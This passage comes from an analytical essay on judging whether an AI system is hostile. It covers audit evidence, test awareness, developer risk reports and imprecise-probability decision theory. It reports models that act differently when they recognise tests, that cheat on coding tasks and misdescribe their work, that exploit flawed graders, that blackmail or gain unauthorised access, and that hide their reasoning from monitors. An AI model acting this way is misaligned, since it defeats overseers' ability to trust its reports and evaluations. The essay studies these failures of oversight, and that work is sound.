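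Yudkowsky and Soares are in effect claiming that friendly conversation is a blind audit. That claim is coherent, but it only removes a reason for reassurance, and they need another argument to show that danger is probable. The cookie example doesn't refute the claim, because a poisoner would bring cookies too. We dismiss that possibility because we already know that very few people poison their colleagues. Nobody has a comparable record for powerful AI systems, so the disagreement is again about how likely we should think danger is before any conversation.

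The charge of unfalsifiability has more force against another part of Yudkowsky and Soares's case, which lists blackmail in experiments, cheating on coding tasks and extreme flattery as signs of alien drives. If such episodes raise the probability of alien drives, their absence from a great many ordinary conversations must lower it at least slightly. Barnett and colleagues stress that this misbehaviour is rare and recognisably human. A commenter on their essay replies that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. If so, the good record of weaker systems is poor evidence about stronger ones, because we would expect that record whether or not the stronger ones were dangerous.

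### Tests that a model recognises

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* observes that the safety of advanced AI increasingly depends on people's ability to audit models before deployment, monitor them in use and investigate incidents. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, can make an otherwise good audit less able, or unable, to detect problems.

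Suppose a hostile system misbehaves in 80% of the tests it mistakes for real situations and in none of the tests it recognises. Suppose also that a benign system passes 95% of tests, whether or not it recognises them. If we start with a credence of 0.10 that a system is hostile, the effect of a pass on that credence depends on how often a hostile system would recognise the test.

| Chance that a hostile system recognises the test | Chance that it passes | Credence after a pass |
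|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.023 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.066 |
| 95% | 96% | 0.101 |

Once that chance exceeds about 27%, a pass no longer justifies full deployment. In the last row, a pass very slightly raises the credence that the system is hostile, because benign systems occasionally fail the test and a hostile system that knows about it doesn't.

Nobody knows this table's figures for real models, but test recognition is becoming more common. For Mythos 5.2, cheema reports test awareness in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores the evidence of test awareness from 1 to 10. A transcript counts if it scores at least 6, which requires a link between the awareness and something the model chose to do. Even so, cheema finds the true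 prevalence "surprisingly unclear", because Anthropic's wording is confusing and the company disclosed only part of the results.

Test results can still carry over to real use when a model suspects it is being tested, as long as it behaves the same either way, a property cheema calls evaluation invariance. Anthropic's written constitution says its Claude models should behave this way, but Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, seems to fall short. On a benchmark of tasks designed to tempt models into cheating, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, and almost never on most tasks, while the next best model, Opus 5.5, cheated about 30% of the time. At first peralice thought Anthropic might have solved the problem, but then found that Fable 5.2 had misdescribed some of its solutions and had exploited a flawed grader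 on an ordinary coding task. Adding a line about a benchmark made Fable 5.2 cheat far less, but had barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice tentatively thinks that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5, and has improved mainly on traps it can distinguish from real work. If so, its benchmark score is weak evidence of how it behaves in real work, much like the result of a blind audit.

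Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, an essay on evaluation awareness, describes two contrasting findings. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that a model took fewer covert actions when it reasoned that it was being evaluated. In 2026, Google DeepMind researchers found that Gemini took more unethical actions when it interpreted an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a hacking contest. In one case it treated blackmail as the puzzle's solution. A benign system might therefore fail a test because it thinks nobody can get hurt, which makes failures, as well as passes, less informative.

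According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested. They disagree about why newer models behaved better, and test awareness is also at issue in that dispute. Even if better training explains all of the improvement, such tests mostly detect systems that do whatever helps them finish a task. A schemer has little to gain from attacking strangers in a test and a good deal to lose. So the improvement may be strong evidence that newer models are less reckless than Mythos 5, but it seems to be only weak evidence that they aren't scheming.

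### What auditors have found

In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the Institute's hacking exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model had internet access and ran without the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's general-release models. XenoSpectrum reports that in one attack the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

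This conduct is much more likely from a misaligned system than from an aligned one, so it is strong evidence of misalignment. It is weaker evidence of scheming, because a patient schemer would avoid an attack that its testers could see in the transcript. Anthropic reports, from studying the network's internal activity, that Mythos 5 is aware that its reckless or destructive actions are transgressive while it takes them. That makes a simple misunderstanding less likely, but a system too eager to complete its task could have the same awareness as a system with its own goals.

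Later checks can find incidents that an earlier search missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 141,000 test transcripts that found three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to outside systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, and staff noticed the gap only while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This found the same four cases and no others of similar or worse severity.

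The second search comes fairly close to one that should have settled the matter. If it had only an even chance of catching each such case, it would have caught all four known ones just 1 time in 16. Its failure to find a fifth is therefore evidence that there isn't one, at least of the same kind. But all four came from tests that one outside partner had built and misconfigured, and Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search. Catching those four is weaker evidence that it would catch misconduct that leaves no trace of internet use. The reviewer was also Claude, and a hostile reviewer might leave out what it found.

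Similar limits apply to monitoring in ordinary use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, its report on tests before release, reports that monitoring of internal use caught the model working around safety checks to finish a user's task in fewer than 0.01% of completions. It found no long-term strategic deception and no sandbagging, which is deliberately doing badly to hide an ability. However, Mythos 5.1 is also among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what its written reasoning contains and at completing side tasks undetected. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A benign model could have the same skills, so they don't show that Mythos 5.1 is hiding anything. But a hostile model with these skills would be more likely to have a clean record, so a clean record is less reassuring.

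### From audit results to a risk rating

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to be adversarial, an examination of how Anthropic trained the current models, and an alignment assessment of them. Each of these alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

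Whether these pieces of evidence add up to "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose each has a likelihood ratio of 1/2. If all four are independent, they take the odds from 1:9 to 1:144, a credence of about 0.007. If a single weakness affects all four, so that together they count as only one, the odds fall only to 1:18, a credence of about 0.053. The developer in the example would choose full deployment at 0.007 and limited deployment at 0.053. Some shared weakness is plausible, because a schemer would try to look good in every assessment, and earlier models might have done the same. The *Risk Report* lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes.

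The *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 raises Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low because of "increased uncertainty" after the cybersecurity incidents. Bayes' rule can justify this in two ways, neither of which treats uncertainty as dangerous in itself. The incidents are evidence of misalignment, and they also show that earlier checks missed something, so those checks should reassure us less than they did.

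Another result in the same document should have no such effect. In a test of running influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 trained without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared too easy to separate the strongest models and used simulated people as targets. The test was designed to measure an ability, and its defects would affect a benign model and a hostile one alike, so the inconclusive result is not evidence about the model's motivations.

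Outside readers have trouble checking how developers turn such findings into a rating. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the risk from Mythos 5.2's misalignment is low and thinks Anthropic usually makes good decisions, but he describes its risk assessments as ultimately "a function of vibes". On biological weapons, he asks what score would have been high enough to trigger stricter rules, and the same question applies to misalignment. Unless a developer says beforehand how likely a result would be from a benign model and from a hostile one, almost any result can seem compatible with the rating the developer already gave.

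### Who looks, and what they publish

Outsiders also have to consider what a company chose not to examine or publish. Suppose a company runs an audit that 90% of benign systems and 30% of hostile ones pass, and it publishes every pass but only half of the failures. If an outsider knows that the company ran the audit, silence is evidence that the system is hostile. Silence follows 5% of audits of benign systems and 35% of audits of hostile ones, so it raises the outsider's credence in hostility from 0.10 to about 0.44. If the outsider thinks there was an even chance that the company ran the audit, silence raises the credence only to 0.125.

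A company can also distort the record by repeating an audit and announcing only one pass. If it runs this audit five times, with independent results, the chance of at least one pass is almost 100% for a benign system and 83% for a hostile one. An outsider who knew about all five attempts, and learned only that at least one was a pass, would lower their credence that the system is hostile from 0.10 to about 0.085. An outsider who thought there was only one attempt would lower it to 0.036 and favour full deployment.

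Anthropic's documents contain no proof that it selects results in this way, and some contain evidence that it doesn't. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes for Mythos Preview, while calling the model the best-aligned it had released. It also published the four incidents and raised its own risk rating. Still, a company with a product to sell has reason to stop looking once the results are good. Anthropic ran most of the tests of Mythos 5.1 itself, and two of the most damaging findings emerged in connection with outsiders' work. The Institute reported the Mythos 5 attacks in August, and Anthropic found the transcripts behind the fourth incident only while preparing material to share with METR.

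Outside evaluators often depend on the company too. When METR (2026) assessed how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, it worked without pay and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed all of this, so readers can allow for it. But to judge how much less the summary should reassure them, they would need to know what Anthropic changed in it and what Anthropic left out of the information it supplied.

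## Representing ignorance by a range of probabilities

The audit calculations all began with a credence, usually 0.10, but the developer has never had a good reason for choosing that number, and she couldn't find one using equal probabilities, counts of goals or random draws. She could still choose a number by intuition, as Carlsmith does. Or she could represent her belief by all the numbers consistent with her evidence, such as the range from 0.02 to 0.30 in the deployment example.

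Philosophers call a belief represented by a range of probabilities an imprecise credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) defines it as a set of probability functions, each of which assigns a probability to every claim the person has beliefs about. The set works like a committee whose members each have an exact opinion on every such claim, and the person holds only the opinions that all the members share.

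When new evidence arrives, each member applies Bayes' rule separately. Suppose the developer's committee runs from 0.02 to 0.30, and her evasion audit comes back inconclusive, a result with a likelihood ratio of 3. The member at 0.02 moves to 0.058, and the member at 0.30 moves to 0.56. All the members are now above 0.047, so they all reject full deployment, and she can reject it too without settling on a single probability. They still disagree about whether limited deployment is better than delay, because some are above 0.43 and others are below it.

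A set of probability functions contains more information than the range of probabilities it produces. If the company has two copies of one system, the probability that each is hostile might range from 0.02 to 0.30 across the set. Every function in the set could still give both copies the same probability, but someone who knew only the two ranges could not infer this.

The philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce and the statistician Peter Walley developed the best-known versions of this view. Levi held that a person may see clearly that, on the available evidence, an exact judgement "would be unwarranted and arbitrary". A reasoner with unlimited computing power and the same evidence would also lack grounds for an exact judgement. None of the three means that people are bad at reading their own minds, or that a range is an estimate of the number someone would reach after more thought.

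### Two coins and a small bonus

One argument for ranges compares two coins. We have watched the first land a hundred times, about half of them heads, and we know it is fair. We know nothing about the second, which may be biased either way. Someone who must give a single probability of heads will probably say 0.5 for both, which doesn't show how much more we know about the first coin. If we use ranges, we assign exactly 0.5 to the first coin and the whole range from 0 to 1 to the second.

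Defenders of single probabilities reply that the two credences respond differently to evidence. If every bias is equally likely, seeing one head raises the credence in heads on the next toss from 1/2 to 2/3 for the coin of unknown bias, but leaves it at 1/2 for the fair coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this but objects that the difference can't justify preferring to bet on the fair coin, as many people do. The objection matters only if that preference is reasonable, which is a separate dispute.

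Ranges also avoid the problem of a probability changing with how the possibilities are divided. A developer who admitted every probability function would have a range of 0 to 1 for "hostile" whether she divided benign systems into one kind or twenty-one.

Another argument concerns small improvements. If two options are exactly equal in value, adding any bonus to one should settle the choice, but a small bonus often doesn't settle a hard choice. Suppose a customer offers the developer a bonus worth 1 for full deployment. The member at 0.02 already favoured full deployment, and the member at 0.30 still favours limited deployment by 20.8. Only members between about 0.047 and 0.058 change sides, so the committee is still divided.

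DiGiovanni's recent statement of the view, *Should you go with your best guess?*, uses the example of pausing AI development. A pause might give safety research time to catch up. But it might come too early, while systems are still too unlike the dangerous ones for the research to help, or it might restrain only the careful developers. Even after a lot of thought, someone may be unable to say whether a pause would make catastrophe more or less likely, yet not think the two equally likely. Suppose an open letter calling for a pause then goes from 34,000 signatures to 40,000. The new signatures are slight evidence in favour of a pause. They would decide the matter for someone who had thought the two equally likely, but it would be strange if they decided it for the person in the example. DiGiovanni offers the case as an illustration and isn't confident that it calls for suspending judgement.

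### Why not average the range?

Somebody who finds 0.10 arbitrary may object that a range from 0.02 to 0.30 has two arbitrary numbers instead of one. DiGiovanni concedes that nobody can justify exact endpoints, and thinks that people's real beliefs are vaguer than any set of probability functions, but argues that a range is still less arbitrary than a point. This is a fair reply when the decision doesn't depend on the endpoints, but in the deployment example it does. If the lower end were 0.05 instead of 0.02, every probability in the range would count against full deployment, so the developer would have to defend the 0.02 about as carefully as she would a single number.

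DiGiovanni argues that taking a weighted average of the probabilities in the range usually doesn't remove the original difficulty, because it returns when we choose the weights. If a developer averages Carlsmith's 25% and Belrose and Pope's 0.1%, but can only say that Carlsmith's figure deserves between 10% and 40% of the weight, the average lies between 2.6% and 10%, and the best option still depends on where. Equal weights bring back the problems of the principle of indifference. The developer would name a number if forced to, but this shows only that she prefers it to other numbers, and she might still do better to have none.

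Experienced forecasters who give exact probabilities for political events do better than chance, which seems to favour exact numbers over ranges. DiGiovanni replies that keeping a range is different from picking a number at random, and that success in forecasting elections and wars may not carry over to unprecedented events. There is also no evidence that unlimited decimal places make forecasts more accurate.

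Forecasters earned their reputation because other people could score them. A scoring rule is "strictly proper" if a forecaster can get the best expected score only by reporting what she really believes. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) relies on a theorem that no strictly proper rule exists for imprecise probabilities. So people who use ranges have a harder time building a record that shows whether their ranges are any good.

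### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person would never have a range of probabilities for a claim, because there is no acceptable rule for making choices based on a range. Let H be a claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow. We are offered Bet A, which loses 10 if H is true and wins 15 otherwise. Immediately afterwards, we are offered Bet B, which wins 15 if H is true and loses 10 otherwise. We know in advance that we will be offered both, we care only about money, and our opinion of H won't change in between. Taking both bets guarantees a gain of 5, so it would be absurd to refuse both.

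With a single credence *p* in H, Bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25*p* and Bet B has an expected value of 25*p* − 10. Bet A is worth taking if *p* is below 0.6 and Bet B if *p* is above 0.4, so at least one is always worth taking. With a range of credences from 0.1 to 0.9, the expected value of each bet runs from −7.5 to 12.5. Many rules for choosing with ranges then allow us to refuse Bet A and then refuse Bet B.

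A company could make the same mistake with two projects. For example, building products on its AI system might be profitable only if the system is benign, and developing tools to contain it only if the system is hostile. Managers who considered each project separately might reject both, even though doing both would make a profit either way.

Elga considers several ways to rule out refusing both bets. One is to always act on the midpoint of the range. But then someone with a range of 0.10 to 0.80 must value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45, which is as suspiciously exact as a credence of 0.45. Another is to say that refusing Bet A narrows the range, so that Bet B becomes attractive. By the same reasoning, a person who could reasonably wear either a raincoat or a suede jacket would become confident of rain by putting on the raincoat. A third is to say that refusing Bet A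 commits us to taking Bet B. Elga objects that someone who cares only about money has the same reasons for and against Bet B whether or not anyone offered her Bet A first.

Elga later found that one rule escapes the argument. *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga, 2012) considers a person who always picks the option with the highest worst-case expected value. If she takes Bet A, she can foresee that she will also take Bet B, because the two together guarantee 5, while Bet A alone could have an expected value as low as −7.5. If she refuses Bet A, she will refuse Bet B as well. Her choice is therefore between 5 and 0, so she takes Bet A. However, the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

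The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the lack of a good rule for choosing wouldn't show that ranges are a bad description of belief. People also have trouble making a series of choices among goods they can't compare, and few conclude that all goods must be comparable. Every member of the committee also prefers taking both bets to refusing both, so someone who can commit to the pair at the start has a decisive reason to do so. Elga's argument is more troubling for people who have to decide one step at a time and can't commit in advance, but a company can usually approve two projects together.

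### Learning that widens the range

White, who defended the principle of indifference, objects that evidence sometimes widens a range, when we would expect it to narrow the range or at least not widen it. Suppose we know nothing about a claim, so our range for it is 0 to 1. Somebody who knows whether it is true writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting the true one on the heads side. We can't see which side is heads. Before the toss, our credence in heads is exactly 1/2.

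The coin lands with the claim facing up. It has therefore landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false, so our credence in heads must equal our credence in the claim, which ranges from 0 to 1. If the denial had landed facing up, the range for heads would also have become 0 to 1. Philosophers call this widening "dilation". White finds it absurd, because we seem to have learned nothing about how the coin landed. He adds that if we know our credence in heads will be 0 to 1 whichever side faces up, it should be 0 to 1 already.

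Safety tests can have the same structure. Suppose the developer has an exact credence of 0.10 that her system is hostile, and a test reveals whether the system recognises that it is being tested. She doesn't know whether hostile or benign systems are more likely to recognise the test. One member of her committee thinks hostile systems recognise it 75% of the time and benign ones 25%. Another thinks the reverse.

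| Result | First member's new credence | Second member's new credence |
|---|---|---|
| System recognises the test | 0.25 | 0.036 |
| System does not recognise it | 0.036 | 0.25 |

Whichever result she gets, her probability therefore goes from a single value of 0.10 to a range of 0.036 to 0.25. Before the test, limited deployment was the best choice under every probability function in her set, but now full deployment is best under one of them. She might wish she had not run the test, even though more information is supposed to improve decisions or at worst leave them unchanged.

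The table also illustrates the usual reply to White. The two results produce the same range, but the members swap positions within it, so the developer learns something different in each case. Each member's expected probability after the test is also 0.10, as Bayes' rule requires. If the members were two people instead of two parts of one person's opinion, they would disagree after the test and neither would have made a mistake. Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar losses of opinion occur in a much broader class of theories, so dilation is not just a peculiarity of using sets. It is still inconvenient, because the developer can undo it only by finding out which kind of system recognises the test more often.

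### Ignorance that never ends

A person who starts with a range of 0 to 1, which looks like the honest way to represent total ignorance, can't narrow it with evidence unless the evidence completely rules out one of the hypotheses. For any other evidence, Bayes' rule will take some starting credence in the range to any number we like between 0 and 1, so the updated range still runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose researchers look inside the developer's system and find something that is 1,000 times as probable if the system is benign as if it is hostile. A member who began at 0.5 that it was hostile falls to about 0.001. But a member who began at 0.9999 falls only to 0.91, and those who began closer to 1 end up higher still. If the committee contains all of them, the range is still 0 to 1, so total ignorance about the system's motivations would be permanent and further tests would be a waste of money.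 Philosophers call this belief inertia. A committee that began between 0.02 and 0.30 would avoid it, because the same finding would take its highest member down to about 0.0004.

Cutting off the extremes isn't always enough. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* considers a coin of unknown bias that lands heads 500 times and tails 500 times. This should convince almost anybody that the coin is close to fair. But if the committee includes every possible opinion about the bias, it includes members who will barely change their minds. A member who reasons as if he had already seen 900,000 heads in a million tosses begins at 0.9 for the next toss and ends at 0.8996. Joyce accepts this result. "You cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance," he writes, because learning requires some earlier view about what the evidence would mean.

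Joyce mentions but doesn't endorse a possible repair, which is to exclude members whose starting credences are too near 0 or 1 and members that rule out any range of biases. Vallinder proves that this fails. Every value in the starting range remains there after any number of tosses, because for each value there is a member whose credence responds too little to the tosses to move away from it.

A record of good behaviour from an AI system raises the same difficulty. If some members expect a hostile system to behave perfectly until it has a real chance at power, a thousand clean tests won't lower the top of the range. The developer can't exclude those members for predicting badly, because they predicted the clean tests as well as the others did. To lower the top of the range, she would need either a reason to think their view of hostile systems is wrong or evidence that such a system couldn't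 fake.

Vallinder argues that anyone who admits every probability function compatible with the evidence faces the problem for almost every claim, because her range would be 0 to 1 for any claim that the evidence didn't logically prove or refute. She could discard functions that gave a low probability to what actually happened, but then the order in which she learned things might matter, and she might end up with no functions left. She could give the functions weights that change with the evidence, which Vallinder thinks is promising but undeveloped. Or she could choose which functions to admit. All three remedies go beyond the evidence, which defenders of ranges criticize everyone else for doing. Seamus Bradley argues that some sets of probabilities are nevertheless better than a single probability at letting people learn while ignoring irrelevant differences in how a problem is described.

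A useful range therefore can't come from ignorance alone, any more than a single number can. If the developer's range is 0.02 to 0.30 instead of 0 to 1, she must have a reason to leave out 0.9. In her case that reason has to be a view about what training tends to produce, and a critic can ask her to defend it.

### Belief and plausibility

Some researchers prefer to report directly how much evidence there is on each side. Lohn (2026) recommends this to policymakers in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. He uses Dempster-Shafer theory, in which belief in a claim is the strength of the evidence for it, and plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it.

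Suppose we have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. We know that one of the six sides has a star, so our belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6. Two sides are blank, so at most four can have stars, and the plausibility of a star is 4/6. Someone who wanted a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three sides we have seen has a star. Lohn writes this as the triplet [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], which gives the certainty for the claim, the certainty against it and the ignorance.

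This looks a lot like a range of probabilities from 1/6 to 4/6, and the two approaches are closely related. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, the beliefs in Dempster and Shafer's theory are always the lowest probabilities in some set of probability functions. But Lohn warns that belief and plausibility may stop being limits on a probability when we combine conflicting sources.

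Lohn applies the triplets to a well-known disagreement. In a study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), a group of people concerned about AI put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.25, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.001, a 250-fold difference. Lohn shows that both groups could have exactly the same evidence for catastrophe. He calculates a probability by dividing the certainty for catastrophe by the sum of the certainty for and the certainty against, which leaves ignorance out. The table applies this formula to his two triplets and shows the result if we count half of the ignorance as favouring catastrophe.

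| | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty of catastrophe | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | 0.4995 | 0.0015 |
| Ignorance | 0.5 | 0.998 |
| Probability, leaving out ignorance | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Probability, splitting ignorance evenly | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Plausibility of catastrophe | 0.5005 | 0.9985 |

On these figures, the groups disagree about how strong the case against catastrophe is and how much is unknown. The table also shows that the results depend heavily on how ignorance is turned into a probability. Leaving ignorance out assumes that the unknown evidence would divide in the same proportions as the known evidence, which for the concerned group means extrapolating from 0.2% of the total. Splitting ignorance evenly multiplies the sceptics' probability by 250, although they have learned nothing new, and shrinks the gap between the groups from 250-fold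 to twofold.

Lohn doesn't claim that the groups had these triplets, and what they said suggests they didn't. The concerned group pointed out that more intelligent species have driven less intelligent ones extinct, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. He infers that the concerned group probably had more evidence for catastrophe in mind, and the sceptics more evidence against it. To find out, somebody would have to ask people how strong they think the evidence is on each side, as he wants policymakers to do.

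### Two experts and several answers

Lohn's method becomes less straightforward when we combine opinions. Suppose one expert assigns 15% to catastrophe and 85% to no catastrophe, while another assigns 20% and 80%. We multiply their figures to find how much weight they jointly give each outcome, which is 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 for catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 for no catastrophe. The remaining 0.29 is the conflict between them.

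Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so catastrophe gets 0.03/0.71, or about 0.042. Ronald Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives catastrophe a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32. The results also change if we treat the experts' remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance, or if we consider each expert only 30% reliable.

| How we treat the experts | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
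|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| The rest is ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

These differences could change the developer's decision. Suppose the experts' figures, 0.15 and 0.20, are probabilities that her system is hostile. Limited deployment is the best option at either figure, so both experts would advise against full deployment. Dempster's rule combines the figures into 0.042, at which full deployment is slightly better. The rule treats each expert as a separate piece of evidence that the system is benign, and two such pieces are stronger than one. That makes sense if the experts studied different things, but it counts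 the same evidence twice if they read the same articles. For that case Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which is more like averaging and would give about 0.17 here. Yager's rule gives her a range from 0.03 to 0.32, and she still has to decide how to act on it.

Lohn calls the variety of rules, and the strange results they sometimes give, an important shortcoming. No rule is always right. Experts who put numbers on the strength of evidence are also still trying "to quantify the unknowable", and may do it less accurately than they estimate probabilities because they have had less practice. He thinks the main benefit is clearer thinking and communication about risk. The two extra questions seem worth asking for that reason, even if nobody combines the answers with a formula.

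### Wide ranges and danger

Lohn expects that ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers", which may motivate more aggressive policy. In his triplet for the concerned group, the plausibility of catastrophe is 0.9985, but the plausibility of no catastrophe is 0.9995, because only 0.0005 of the evidence counts against it. Anyone alarmed by the first number should be at least as reassured by the second. For a person with no evidence, both plausibilities would be 1.

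Ranges are symmetrical in the same way. If the developer's credence that her system is hostile runs from 0.02 to 0.30, her credence that it is benign runs from 0.70 to 0.98, an equally wide range. The width isn't a reliable measure of how little she knows, either. In the case of dilation, her range widened when she learned something. Two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other can also leave us with a wide range despite plenty of evidence.

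A wide range limits how confident she can be that the system is safe. A range 0.28 wide has an upper end of at least 0.28, and no range wider than about 0.047 can support full deployment at every probability in it. Ignorance can therefore be enough to stop the committee from agreeing on full deployment. But the committee can agree to reject full deployment only if the lower end of the range is above 0.047, and the developer needs evidence or an argument about the system to justify that.

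Even the first effect comes from the payoffs. If full deployment of a hostile system caused a loss of 10 instead of 90, it would be the best option at any credence in hostility below 0.5. Every credence from 0.02 to 0.30 would then support full deployment, so the developer could go ahead without learning more about her system's motivations.

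## Ambiguity aversion: preferring known odds

A range of 0.02 to 0.30 doesn't settle which option the developer should choose, so she needs another basis for deciding. One candidate is ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown odds. Many people have this preference about ordinary bets. If it is reasonable, it might justify caution without any claim that the system is probably dangerous.

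### Ellsberg's urn

The standard example comes from the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Somebody draws a ball at random, and a winning bet on its colour pays $100.

| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

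Most people choose red from the first two bets and "black or yellow" from the last two. They take the known odds both times, but no single set of probabilities fits both choices. Choosing red over black implies that red is more probable. Choosing "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" implies that black is more probable than red, since yellow appears in both bets.

The choices break the sure-thing principle, a rule central to the statistician Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice. It implies that if two bets pay the same when the ball is yellow, the size of that payment shouldn't affect which bet we prefer. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people don't want to follow Savage's rules in such cases, and that their behaviour is deliberate and orderly. He had tried his examples on leading theorists. Some obeyed the principle and some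 cheerfully broke it, and Savage himself was among those who broke it. A minority preferred the unknown odds both times, and Ellsberg considered them just as reasonable.

*How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, by Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, reports that later experiments have generally confirmed the majority pattern in the standard set-up. But the strength of the preference varies with the known probability, and some studies find that people prefer unknown odds when they stand to lose money. The finding about losses matters here because arguments for caution about AI are mostly about losses. In the paper's own experiment, which looked for the known odds at which people became indifferent between the two kinds of bet, ambiguity aversion appeared only as a secondary effect.

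### Two models and the developer's choice

Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave the best-known formal account. A person has a set *C* of probability functions and values each option *f* at its lowest expected utility over that set:

*V*(*f*) = min over *P* in *C* of E_*P*[*u*(*f*)]

Here *u* is how much she values each outcome, and she chooses the option with the highest *V*. If we count utility in dollars, the bet on red is worth $33 and the bet on black nothing, while "red or yellow" is worth $33 and "black or yellow" $67. The model therefore reproduces Ellsberg's pattern.

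Under the standard theory, someone who prefers *f* to *g* must also prefer a coin toss between *f* and any third bet to a coin toss between *g* and that bet. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third bet pays a fixed amount, because an uncertain bet can act as a hedge. For example, someone who tosses a fair coin to choose whether to bet on black or yellow wins with probability 1/3, whatever the mix of black and yellow balls in the urn.

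In the deployment example, with a range of 0.02 to 0.30, the lowest expected values are −20 for full deployment, 1.8 for limited deployment and 0 for delay. The developer therefore chooses limited deployment. The lower end of her range doesn't affect this choice, even if it is raised to 0.29. But if the upper end were 0.50, the lowest expected value of limited deployment would be −1 and she would delay.

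Ignoring everything except the worst case seems extreme, and Ellsberg's own rule was milder. It takes a weighted average of an option's expected value on the person's best estimate and its lowest expected value, with more weight on the first the more she trusts the estimate. Suppose the developer's best estimate is 0.04, at which full deployment is worth 6 and limited deployment 5.44. Under this rule, she should deploy fully only if she gives the estimate more than about 97.5% of the weight. Her estimate favours full deployment by so little that even slight distrust of it makes limited deployment the better choice.

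Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, take all the probabilities in the set into account. A person gives each probability function *P* a weight *μ*(*P*), according to how likely she thinks it is to be the right one. She values an option at

*V*(*f*) = Σ *μ*(*P*) · *φ*(E_*P*[*u*(*f*)])

where *φ* is an increasing function. If *φ* is a straight line, only the average matters. If *φ* is concave, so that it rises less and less steeply, a low expected value hurts more than an equally high one helps, and she is averse to ambiguity.

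Suppose the developer gives a weight of 13/14 to a credence of 0.02 and 1/14 to a credence of 0.30, which average 0.04. Let *φ* leave positive expected values alone and double negative ones. (This function has a kink at zero, but a smooth curve could give the same result.) Full deployment is worth 8 at the lower credence and −20 at the higher one, so its value is (13 × 8 − 2 × 20)/14, or about 4.6. Limited deployment is still worth 5.44, so she chooses it. A second developer with the same *φ*, who knows from a long record that the probability is 0.04, values full deployment at 6 and chooses that.

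Both developers think there is a 4% chance that the system is hostile, and they face the same payoffs. They choose differently because only one of them doesn't know the odds. On this view, ignorance can change what we should do without changing the probability of danger. Klibanoff and colleagues stress that their model separates ambiguity, which belongs to a person's beliefs, from her attitude towards it. But the model requires exact weights, and a developer who couldn't defend a single credence will have trouble defending a weight of 13/14.

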